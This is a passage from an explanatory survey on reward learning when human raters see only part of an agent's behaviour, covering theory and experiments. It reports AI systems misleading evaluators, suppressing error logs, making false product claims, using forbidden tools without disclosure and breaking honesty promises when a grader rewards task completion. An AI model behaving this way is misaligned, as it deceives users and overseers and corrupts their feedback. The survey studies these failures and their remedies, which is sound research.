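The penalty reduces the harm when a flawed response looks the same to the teacher as a sound one. The two get the same implicit reward, so ideal DPO training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gave nine sound answers for every flawed one that looked identical before training, it would still do so afterward. RLHF with the same penalty would have the same effect. Neither method protects against a flawed answer that looks better to the teacher than a sound one.

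DPO and RLHF are not always equivalent, so the theorem may not carry over exactly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two are equivalent only under an implicit assumption. When it fails, DPO favours improvement over the starting model rather than agreement with human preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that either method can perform better when the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the right answer. But neither difference gives the learner information about what the teacher couldn't see.

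### Limited data and teachers who adapt

Real training never has unlimited comparisons, and it rarely finds the best policy for the reward it has learned. Emmons told Filan that the team had not analysed how training would reach that policy. With less data, the learner's estimates scatter around the observation return rather than the true return, so having less data does not in itself solve the problem. It does mean that the learner must generalise to fill the gaps. Lang and Forré note that work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, aims to have the learner generalise to the true objective anyway. Incomplete training can also help by accident, since an agent that never tries suppressing errors never learns that doing so is rewarded.

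A more serious objection is that Lang and colleagues hold the teacher's belief fixed, whereas a real teacher may learn the agent's habits. Filan described the difficulty as finding an equilibrium, where the teacher's belief about hiding matches the behavior of the agent that results from it. The agent will overjustify if the teacher thinks hiding is very likely, and will hide things if the teacher thinks it very unlikely.

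In the installation examples, learning can improve the agent's policy but does not always lead to the best one. Suppose the teacher updates its beliefs between rounds of training, with p at 0.5 and r at 1. A trusting teacher discovers that the agent has been hiding CUDA failures and becomes suspicious of silent logs. The agent then switches to ordinary logging, which is the best policy, and silent logs stop appearing. With NumPy, a teacher who discovers that the agent has been skipping the work also stops trusting silence. The agent then switches to verbose logging, which raises the true return from 0 to 1.5 out of a possible 2. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of success, learning cannot settle on the best policy, because a teacher who knew that the agent always stopped would trust silence completely, and the next round of training would favour suppressing errors.

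In the NumPy case, then, learning replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification, which may be an improvement. Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification is a drawback of caution and did not regard it as a new danger. Filan rather liked the idea of a robot that works to keep people informed, especially for people who have to design the next robot.

However, the teacher has to find out about the habit, and the logs don't show it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labellers examples of the agent's current behaviour between rounds, so that their beliefs about its abilities stay current as it trains. The examples must be representative, because choosing flattering ones would manipulate the labellers. For the CUDA agent, the examples would also have to include the suppressed error messages.

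## What happens in experiments that vary how much the teacher sees?

The ideal experiment would let some teachers see everything and others only part, keep everything else the same, and compare what the learners learned with what the teachers wanted. It is hard to find teachers who have both a known goal and realistic beliefs. Experimenters can program a simulated teacher's goal, which makes the learner's mistakes easy to measure, but they must also program its beliefs, which may not be realistic. Real people have realistic beliefs, but experimenters can't directly check what they want. Researchers often get around this by giving people a task with a checkable answer, such as deciding whether a program works.

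Few studies have both realistic beliefs and a known goal. Some of the most relevant ones also keep what the teacher sees fixed and vary something else, which limits what we can learn from them.

### Raters with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people little time to check a language model's work and measured how often they misjudged it before and after the model's RLHF training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide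 whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers knew which outputs were right because people without a time limit had determined the answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its work more often. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward based on people's judgments of the same task and once with a general reward based on public votes between chatbot replies.

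| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

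We can use these figures to work out whether evaluators accepted more wrong outputs or rejected fewer right ones. Suppose the share of right outputs did not change. The rise in approval is the increase in wrong outputs accepted minus the increase in right outputs rejected, and the rise in errors is their sum. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so almost all of the change came from evaluators accepting more wrong programs. For questions with the general reward, they accepted about 8.4 points more wrong answers and rejected about 1 point fewer right ones. Both results are deceptive inflation when the reference policy is the model before RLHF.

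The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In the question task, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

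Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their results can't show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped. They also didn't train any model on the evaluators' hurried verdicts. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The closest they came to giving the teacher a wider view was a control experiment that rewarded true correctness. That model improved at the task, and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the damage came from what the reward didn't check, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

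The question-answering results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage, and the critics estimated that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models lacked the information to distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

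They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it give its reasoning before its answer. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the original restrictions on the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Chandna and colleagues call the missing text a major bug and think it greatly inflated the original results. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF, with sensible data, teaches models to mislead people. Their second comparison is still better evidence about limited views than the original experiment, because it changed only who could read the passage. But the teacher and the learner gained the passage together, so the comparison does not separate the effects of what each could see. No human evaluators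 judged the retrained models either.

This criticism applies less to the programming results. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the training.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed what the same person knew between two ratings. They asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy a product. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated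 the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, as in standard RLHF. The other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase, a method Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

Because the researchers had assigned the requirements, they could score each person's choice. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

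| Chatbot | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants at first rated the two chatbots almost identically, although the RLHF chatbot left them much worse off. Their initial ratings of the RLHF chatbot had no significant correlation with how well they had done. This fits the prediction that a teacher must give the same rating to outcomes that look the same. Once participants could see the outcomes, their average ratings of the two chatbots differed by more than a point.

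The change between the two ratings is strong evidence that ratings depend on what the teacher sees, because the person and the conversation stayed the same. Some of the drop might come from asking people to reconsider right after giving them bad news. But the same procedure left the average rating of the RLHS chatbot almost unchanged, so asking for a second rating does not explain the drop on its own.

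This experiment comes close to having both a known goal and realistic beliefs, but only in its final test. The participants did not train either chatbot. During training, a larger language model played both customer and evaluator and supplied 10,000 comparisons. In these simulations, immediate ratings kept rising while true utility fell below zero. In one case, the RLHF chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did.

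The simulated outcomes can help even if some are inaccurate. An evaluator who rates at the end of a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more optimistic by exaggerating. In RLHS, a separate prediction determines the outcome. This prediction may be wrong, but it does not depend on the conversation, so the chatbot cannot influence it by exaggerating.

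The effects also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of questions that tests whether a model makes up answers, the original model scored 0.41. After training only on shopping conversations, the RLHF version scored 0.38 and the RLHS version 0.52. On some related tests the RLHF version did slightly better than the original, so the evidence that RLHF makes models less honest in general is weaker than the evidence from the shopping task.

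### Raters who see the result but not the actions

An AI agent that searches the web or places an order may take many steps before it produces anything for a person to judge. Li and colleagues studied agents that could improve their results through actions raters would not see. The tasks were role-playing, online shopping and answering questions by searching. Before reinforcement learning, the language models already deceived in the role-playing and shopping tasks. After reinforcement learning for task success, the deception rate was close to 100% in all three tasks. In the search task, some agents used forbidden tools without disclosing it.

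Li and colleagues' training method, e-PoG, brought the deception rate close to zero. Its agents also succeeded without forbidden tools more often than agents trained with the strongest alternative method, by an average of 15.3% in the search task and 39.8% in the shopping task. The agents therefore did not need to deceive to do well.

These results compare training methods, not raters who see different amounts of what the agent does. They show that agents trained for success can come to rely on hidden actions, but not how much of the deception would disappear if raters read the log. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same agent twice with the same kind of feedback, once from raters who see only the result and once from raters who also see the actions.

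An agent could acquire such habits because they led to reward, without any idea of what the grader wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also adjust their behaviour to what they believe about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents about an automated grader and OpenAI's leadership. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped.

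The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

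Højmark and colleagues vary what the model believes the grader and the user each prefer, but not what either can see, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about the effects of a limited view. Still, a model that follows the grader over the user might exploit a gap in the grader's view as soon as it recognises one, without first learning by trial and error that doing so is rewarded.

### An operator who sees more than the robot

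In the arm-choice experiment from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a block lay outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it in place. Some operators stood in the scene and could see the block directly. Others had the same view as the robot but already knew where the block was. In a third set of demonstrations, operators also had the robot's view but first made the robot lean over to look for the block. The researchers trained the robot on each type of demonstration and ran 30 trials for each.

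| Operator during demonstrations | Robot chose correct arm | Robot picked and placed block |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, knew the location | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, searched first | 100% | 60% |

The operator who saw the block directly was a worse teacher than the one who searched for it, because the robot lacked the cue that operator used to choose each arm. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have provided that cue.

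Without the search, restricting the operator's view made almost no difference. The search let the robot learn to look first and then choose an arm. The gap between searching and not searching is too large to be chance (95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 points), but the evidence comes from a single task and one type of robot model. Even after learning to choose the correct arm, the robot failed to pick and place the block in 40% of trials.

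This experiment uses real operators and a known goal, and it varies what the operators see. But it tests whether a robot can copy an action successfully, not whether it can work out what the operator wanted.

### Advice in a partly hidden maze

People can also guide an agent while it is acting. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked people with no experience of machine learning to steer agents through a Minecraft maze with the arrow keys. The goal was to find a character near the end. Participants saw the maze from above, with part of it hidden, and also from the agent's point of view. The first experiment had 24 participants. The second had 30, and added water that ended the attempt with a penalty if the agent entered it.

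Each participant taught four agents. One followed each instruction for a single step, one for five steps, and one for a single step after a two-second pause. The fourth followed an instruction only 60% of the time. Participants found this agent the most frustrating and rated it lowest for intelligence and performance.

Srivastava and colleagues assessed the effect of a restricted view by comparing their results with an earlier experiment by Krening and Feigh, in which people could see the whole environment. The agent that paused received the worst ratings in the earlier experiment, but its ratings improved more than any other agent's when part of the maze was hidden. A pause may be more useful when the teacher needs time to take in what has just come into view, but the comparison can't establish this because the ratings came from different people in separate experiments.

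All four agents also earned less reward in the partly hidden mazes. However, that reward measures success at a task the researchers set, and the agents learned from it as well as from people's advice. The experiment therefore shows more about what makes teaching frustrating than about whether an agent can learn a person's goal from advice based on a partial view.

### A teacher who sees little of the learner

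A teacher who knows the task perfectly may still choose unhelpful demonstrations if they have seen too little of the learner. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues studied this with simulated teachers and learners in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023). In their experiments, the learner already has a goal, and the teacher has to work out what it is to help.

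The learner moves around a small grid with four coloured doors and their matching keys, and wants to open one particular door. Depending on the trial, it sees an area of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells, or the whole grid. The teacher doesn't know the learner's goal or how much the learner can see. After watching either a full attempt or only the first ten actions, the teacher updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a demonstration for a larger grid. The score is the learner's reward in the larger grid minus a penalty that rises with the demonstration's length.

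One teacher knew exactly how a learner with a given goal and view behaves. Another used an approximate model, in which the learner moves at random until it knows where an object is, then heads almost straight for that object. The table gives each teacher's average score over 400 trials.

| Learner's view | Exact model, full attempt | Exact model, ten actions | Approximate model, full attempt | Approximate model, ten actions |
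|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 cells | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| 5 × 5 cells | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Whole grid | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

When the teacher saw a full attempt, using the approximate model instead of the exact one lowered the score by at most 0.10. When the teacher saw only ten actions, it lowered the score by between 0.23 and 0.48. Watching for longer let the teacher correct early mistakes, most obviously when the learner revealed its goal by picking up a key.

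In one trial, a learner that wanted the purple door and could see only 3 × 3 cells happened to explore near the yellow key. The teacher with the approximate model concluded that the learner wanted the yellow door and could see the whole grid. The teacher with the exact model avoided this mistake, because a learner that wanted the yellow door and could see the whole grid would have taken a different path.

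After only ten actions, the teacher with the approximate model scored lower for all three views than a teacher that ignored the actions and always chose the demonstration with the best average score across all possible learners. The second teacher scored 0.13, 0.36 and 0.79. This result depends on demonstrations carrying a penalty. Without one, a teacher can show every learner everything and has little need to understand any of them.

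The simulation makes these comparisons exact, because the researchers know the learner's real goal and can give both teachers the same ten actions. It cannot show how well a human teacher would interpret those actions.

A teacher with a limited view may be able to choose which part of the learner's behaviour to see. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) let a simulated teacher watch only one attempt per round but choose where that attempt starts. The teacher picks a starting point that should reveal the most about what the learner still has wrong, then chooses its next demonstration based on what it sees. Zayanov and colleagues found this method effective in a simulated driving task, despite the limited feedback.

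## Can the goal be recovered if the learner knows what the teacher believes?

An observation-aware learner takes into account what the teacher saw and believed. It can treat the rating of a clear floor as an average over what might have happened to the toys, then try to work out the value of each possibility. Lang and colleagues prove how much such a learner can work out from unlimited comparisons. They assume it knows the teacher's beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic, but a learner that knows less can't work out anything that this one can't.

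### Solving for the hidden values

In the toy example, the teacher's choices reveal that a clear floor rates 8 points above a messy one. The learner also knows that, on seeing a clear floor, this teacher gives "boxed" a probability of 0.9 and "cupboard" a probability of 0.1. If leaving the toys out is worth 0, boxing them is worth x and forcing them into the cupboard is worth y, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 8

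The true values, x = 10 and y = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do the pairs (9, −1), (8, 8) and (0, 80). Lowering x by 1 and raising y by 9 never changes the rating, and more comparisons between clear and messy floors would only confirm the 8. A learner that settled on x = 0 and y = 80 would force every toy into the cupboard, despite having perfect data and a correct model of the teacher's beliefs.

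Now suppose the teacher sometimes hears a crash before seeing a clear floor. The crash makes the cupboard more likely, so the teacher gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The teacher picks this clear floor over a messy one exactly half the time, so its rating is 0:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0

This means y = −x, and substituting that into the earlier equation gives 0.8x = 8. The learner therefore gets x = 10 and y = −10, the true values. It can work out that broken toys are bad from a teacher who never saw any, because the rating fell as the cupboard became more likely.

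Fixing "left out" at 0 does no harm, because a shared constant doesn't affect which policy is best. But the solution also relies on the assumption that the value depends only on where the toys end up. Another teacher might like the box and the cupboard equally, at 8 points each, but give up 8 points to avoid a crash. This teacher would also rate a clear floor at 8 when there was no crash and at 0 when there was. The learner can tell the two teachers apart only by assuming that noise doesn't matter.

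### The general result

Theorem 5.2 in Lang and colleagues extends this reasoning to any number of trajectories and observations. The teacher's beliefs form a table B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the teacher gives to that trajectory after that observation. Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives B·G, which lists the return the teacher expects after each observation.

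Unlimited comparisons determine this list up to a shared constant, just as they determine the returns when the teacher has full information. The learner must then work backwards from B·G to G, and two ideas from linear algebra describe what can go wrong.

The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every rating the same. Formally, it contains every list of numbers that B turns into a list of zeros. For example, when the teacher's only belief about a clear floor is 0.9 to 0.1, lowering the box's return by 1 and raising the cupboard's by 9 is in the kernel.

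The rule Γ takes a reward for each state and adds up the rewards along each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of state rewards could produce. Not every return function is in im Γ, because trajectories share states. For example, a reward for having the toys in the box raises the return of every trajectory that ends with them there, whether or not there was a crash.

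The theorem says that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains nothing but zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

The proof follows almost directly from these definitions. If G̃ fits the feedback, its ratings differ from those of G by at most a constant, so the difference between G̃ and G is in the kernel once that constant is removed. Both functions come from state rewards, so their difference does too. Conversely, adding a G′ from the kernel to G changes no rating, and adding a constant shifts all the ratings equally, so the teacher's choices stay the same.

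With crashes included, the toy example has five trajectories but only three observations. If the five returns could vary independently, the learner could trade 1 point on the box for 9 on the cupboard after a quiet tidy, and separately trade 1 for 1 after a crash. But if the box has the same value in both cases, and so does the cupboard, the same trade must satisfy both ratios. Only a trade of zero does, so there is no ambiguity.

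The restriction on the returns is as important as the belief model. Suppose a given trajectory always produces the same observation, and the teacher considers only trajectories that could have produced what they saw. Giving every trajectory its observation return then reproduces all of the teacher's ratings, so knowing the beliefs cannot by itself rule out the naive learner's answer. The restriction rules it out here because the naive answer requires boxed toys to be worth 8 after a quiet tidy and 0 after a crash.

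Emmons described the same idea to Filan without the algebra. A learner that only ranks whole trajectories will favour those in which the person sees proof of good work, but one that infers rewards for states might discover which part of those trajectories the person liked and provide it without the proof.

In larger tasks, some ambiguity is likely to remain. If k trajectories look the same, their shared rating leaves k − 1 of their returns undetermined unless something else restricts them. If each of 20 steps could fail silently, state rewards reduce the unknowns from more than a million to about twenty, but a log that always looks the same still provides only one equation. In their post about the paper, Lang and colleagues warn that the ambiguity usually remains. Lang and Forré apply the same method to beliefs about features of a trajectory.

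### What makes an outcome recoverable

The crash helps because it changes how likely the teacher thinks each hidden state is, and other clues can do the same. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look identical to a teacher who knows how the agent behaves. The odds the teacher assigns to them depend on whether the agent spends one step or two out of sight, so the difference in delay gives the learner a second equation, which removes the ambiguity.

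Random errors in the teacher's view can be easier to correct than a permanent blind spot. In another example, two actions are worth −1 and 2, and an unreliable signal indicates the correct action two-thirds of the time. The teacher knows how reliable the signal is and starts with no reason to favor either action, so it rates the two signals 0 and 1. With β at 1, a full-information teacher would prefer the better action 95% of the time, but this teacher does so only 58% of the time. The learner can still recover the true 3-point difference between the actions exactly, without knowing which signals the teacher saw, provided it knows how often they are wrong.

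This doesn't work for every unreliable signal. Suppose there are three actions, and the third produces each signal with a probability exactly halfway between those of the other two. Each action has its own pattern of signals, so anyone who saw enough signals from one action could identify it. But Lang and colleagues show that ratings based on one signal at a time don't determine the three actions' values.

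### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Now suppose the crash is a weaker clue and lowers the teacher's trust from 0.9 only to 0.85. The rating after a crash is then 7. A learner that knows both beliefs still gets 10 and −10, but one that assumes 0.80 instead of 0.85 has to solve

0.9x + 0.1y = 8
0.8x + 0.2y = 7

and gets x = 9 and y = −1. A mistake of five percentage points about one belief has hidden nearly all the harm of breaking toys.

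| Trust the learner assumes after a crash | Inferred value of box | Inferred value of cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.7 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.85 (correct) | 10 | −10 |
| 0.88 | 13 | −37 |

The gap between the box and the cupboard is the fall in the rating divided by the fall in trust. If the rating falls by 1 point and trust by 0.05, the gap is 20. A learner that assumes trust fell by 0.10 gets a gap of 10, and one that assumes 0.02 gets 50. When the crash lowers trust to 0.5, the same error of 0.05 has much less effect. Assuming 0.45 gives about 9.8 for the box and −8 for the cupboard.

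The box still ranks highest in all four rows of the table, so a robot that can always use the box would behave correctly. The errors matter when it has to choose between other options. If the box is full, a learner that assumed 0.75 would prefer the cupboard to leaving the toys out. Even estimates of 9 for the box and −1 for the cupboard can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a quick method boxes the toys 80% of the time and forces them into the cupboard otherwise, while a careful method boxes them 65% of the time and leaves them out otherwise. The careful method is better, averaging 6.5 points to the quick method's 6, but this learner calculates 5.85 for the careful method and 7 for the quick one.

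Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 limits how large such errors can be. It applies when the ambiguity is zero and the error in the belief table is small enough, and it says that

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars denote the size of a list of returns, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. The number ρ is an upper limit on the error in the belief table, and Q depends only on the teacher's true beliefs and on which return functions are possible. Halving ρ therefore halves the limit on the error in the returns. The theorem also limits the error in the value of any policy, so a good enough belief model leads to a nearly optimal policy.

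How reassuring this is depends on Q and on what counts as "small enough". Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound for cases with as many observations as unknown returns, which fits the toys if we count only where they end up. When the crash lowers trust to 0.5, that bound covers mistakes of up to 13 percentage points about this belief. For a mistake of five percentage points, it guarantees that no value is wrong by more than about 16 points, and the actual error is less than 3 points. When the crash lowers trust only to 0.85, the bound covers mistakes of up to 1.4 percentage points, so it does not apply to the example with 0.80. Even for a mistake of 1.4 percentage points, it guarantees only that the error is below about 440 points.

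*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) reaches similar conclusions about models of human behaviour in general. It shows that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The toy examples show how both can be true. For any fixed clue, a small enough mistake about the teacher's belief has a limited effect, but that limit grows without bound as the clue gets weaker.

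The learner also needs far more data when the clue is weak. With 1,000 comparisons between each kind of clear floor and a messy one, chance leaves the cupboard's value uncertain by about 17 points either way if the crash lowers trust to 0.85, but by less than 2 points if it lowers trust to 0.5. More comparisons would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct a wrong belief model.

The method also relies on knowing exactly how often the teacher makes each choice. Filan found it strange to infer precisely how much someone prefers an option from how often they make a mistake, and Emmons agreed that this is a generous assumption. Filan suggested that asking people to choose between gambles could reveal the same information with weaker assumptions. A wrong value for β matters less because it only rescales the inferred returns.

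### A test with simulated teachers

Lang and colleagues tried the method on the examples in which an agent installs CUDA or NumPy. They kept the usual training procedure, which adjusts the state rewards until they predict the teacher's choices, but used the simulated teacher's exact beliefs to make the predictions. In three of the four settings, the observation-aware learner found the best policy and the naive learner did not.

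| Setting | Naive learner's choice | Observation-aware learner's choice | Best choice | Teacher's average rating, naive and observation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Ordinary logging | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Ordinary logging | Stop | Stop | −2.5 and −4.4 |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.9 | Skip | Ordinary logging | Ordinary logging | 4.5 and 1.75 |
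| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Ordinary logging | Ordinary logging | 1.5 and −0.25 |

The ratings for NumPy are relative to the true value of skipping it. In all three successes, the teacher gives the better policy a lower rating. The observation-aware learner infers the teacher's goal more accurately, but the teacher still cannot see what the agent did. A developer who judged the two agents by the same teacher's approval would therefore choose the naive one each time.

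For NumPy, the learner can work out every return from the feedback. When Python isn't installed, the teacher can compare a log that contains an error with an empty log and see that the error lowers the return by 1 point. If an error lowers the return by the same amount after Python is installed, the learner can add 1 point to the value of a visible NumPy failure to get the value of skipping NumPy. A trusting teacher rates a silent log 4.5 points above that value and gives a silent success a probability of 0.9, so the success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. A suspicious teacher rates the silent log only 0.5 points above that value but gives the success a probability of 0.1, so the learner again gets 5, which is the correct value.

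In the CUDA example, success with ordinary logging and success with suppressed errors look the same to the teacher. Both are worth 11, but the learner can infer only their average, weighted by the teacher's beliefs. If the teacher considers them equally likely, values of 1 for ordinary logging and 21 for suppressed errors would fit the feedback just as well. With a 50% chance of success, ordinary logging is only half a point better than suppressing errors, so shifting slightly more than half a point from success with ordinary logging to success with suppressed errors is enough to make suppression look best. This ambiguity explains the failed case, and more comparisons would not have resolved it.

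The same kind of ambiguity exists when CUDA has a 10% chance of success, so the theory did not guarantee that the learner would choose to stop. Lang and colleagues attribute its choice to luck. The learner did have more room for error, because stopping beats the next best policy by 3.5 points instead of 0.5. Still, the theory fully explains only the two NumPy successes, which come from one small environment with a known belief table.

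### Choosing among objectives that fit

A correct belief model can even make the result worse. In Lang and colleagues' Example C.29, two of the three actions look the same to the teacher. Suppose these lookalikes are worth 1 each and the third action is worth 2. The naive learner gives both lookalikes their shared rating of 1, which happens to be right, and chooses the third action. An observation-aware learner correctly treats the rating as an average. If the teacher considers the lookalikes equally likely, values of 5 and −3 also fit the feedback, and a learner that settled on these would choose the lookalike it values at 5, which is actually worth 1.

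The naive learner is right here only because the lookalikes have equal values. But its mistakes are limited, since it never values an outcome above the best or below the worst of those the teacher thought might have happened. The observation-aware learner's mistakes are not limited in this way. In another example with three actions, Lang and colleagues show that the feedback is always compatible with an objective that ranks a particular action highest, even if that action is the worst of the three.

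This problem also arises with feedback other than comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far a person's behaviour determines their goal. They treat errors in the behavioural model and the remaining ambiguity about the goal as separate problems, so solving one does not solve the other. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among the objectives that fit, and suggest looking for methods that act conservatively.

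One conservative approach is to choose the policy with the best worst case across all objectives that fit. This works in Example C.29 because the third action is certain to be worth 2, while either lookalike could be worth much less than 1.

It works less well for the toys. Suppose there are no crashes, the robot can always use the box, and the learner knows only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 8 and that every value lies between −10 and 10. Boxing the toys every time could be worth as little as 7.8, because the cupboard could be worth 10. Using the box 90% of the time and the cupboard 10% of the time is worth exactly 8 under every objective consistent with what the learner knows. The cautious learner therefore breaks toys one time in ten to match what the teacher already believes.

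*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a related method for language models. It considers all the reward functions that explain the preference data well enough and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous version of the model. This protects against changes that might make the model worse, but it can preserve a bad starting point. A robot that already forced every toy into the cupboard would keep doing so, because under some objectives that fit the data, any change would be a loss.

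*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises worst-case regret, the most a policy could lose compared with the best one. It considers all reward functions within a fixed distance of the one the learner has inferred. This makes sense if the inferred reward is roughly right. But if a learner estimating the toy values had started from 0 and 80, the true reward function would be included only if the distance allowed the cupboard's value to change by 90 points. The distance would have to reflect what the teacher could not see as well as how many comparisons the learner had.

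Caution therefore works better when the learner has some knowledge from outside the feedback. For the toys, it would be enough to know that forcing them into the cupboard is never better than boxing them. This rules out every solution in which y is greater than x. Then boxing the toys every time is a best policy under all the remaining objectives, even though the learner still does not know exactly what either outcome is worth.

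## What if the teacher's beliefs are not known?

The observation-aware learner could solve for the toy values because it had the teacher's exact beliefs. A real learner would have to find those out, most obviously from the feedback it already has. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner can't work out both what a person wants and how they go about getting it from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

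### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, mistakes and false beliefs. The learner knows the behaviour π perfectly and has to find a pair that fits it:

p(R) = π

Every reward function fits the person's policy π, because one possible planner ignores what the person wants and always produces π. So the learner has no safe policy. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

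Most of these planners are absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, meaning a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A pair that fits can't be much simpler than the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person hates everything they do and always does what they hate most. In a third, the person wants to do exactly what they do, which is close to the naive learner's mistake of concluding that a teacher who picks clear floors wants clear floors.

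A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, and support it by pointing out that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. Their measure also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the true explanation the shortest code.

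One rival explanation causes trouble even if the conjecture is false. Suppose a person wants R and pursues it imperfectly. Someone who wanted the opposite of R, and pursued the opposite of what they wanted, would behave in the same way. The program describing this second explanation is only a few symbols longer. A learner that settled on it would work against the person.

### When a belief hides the goal

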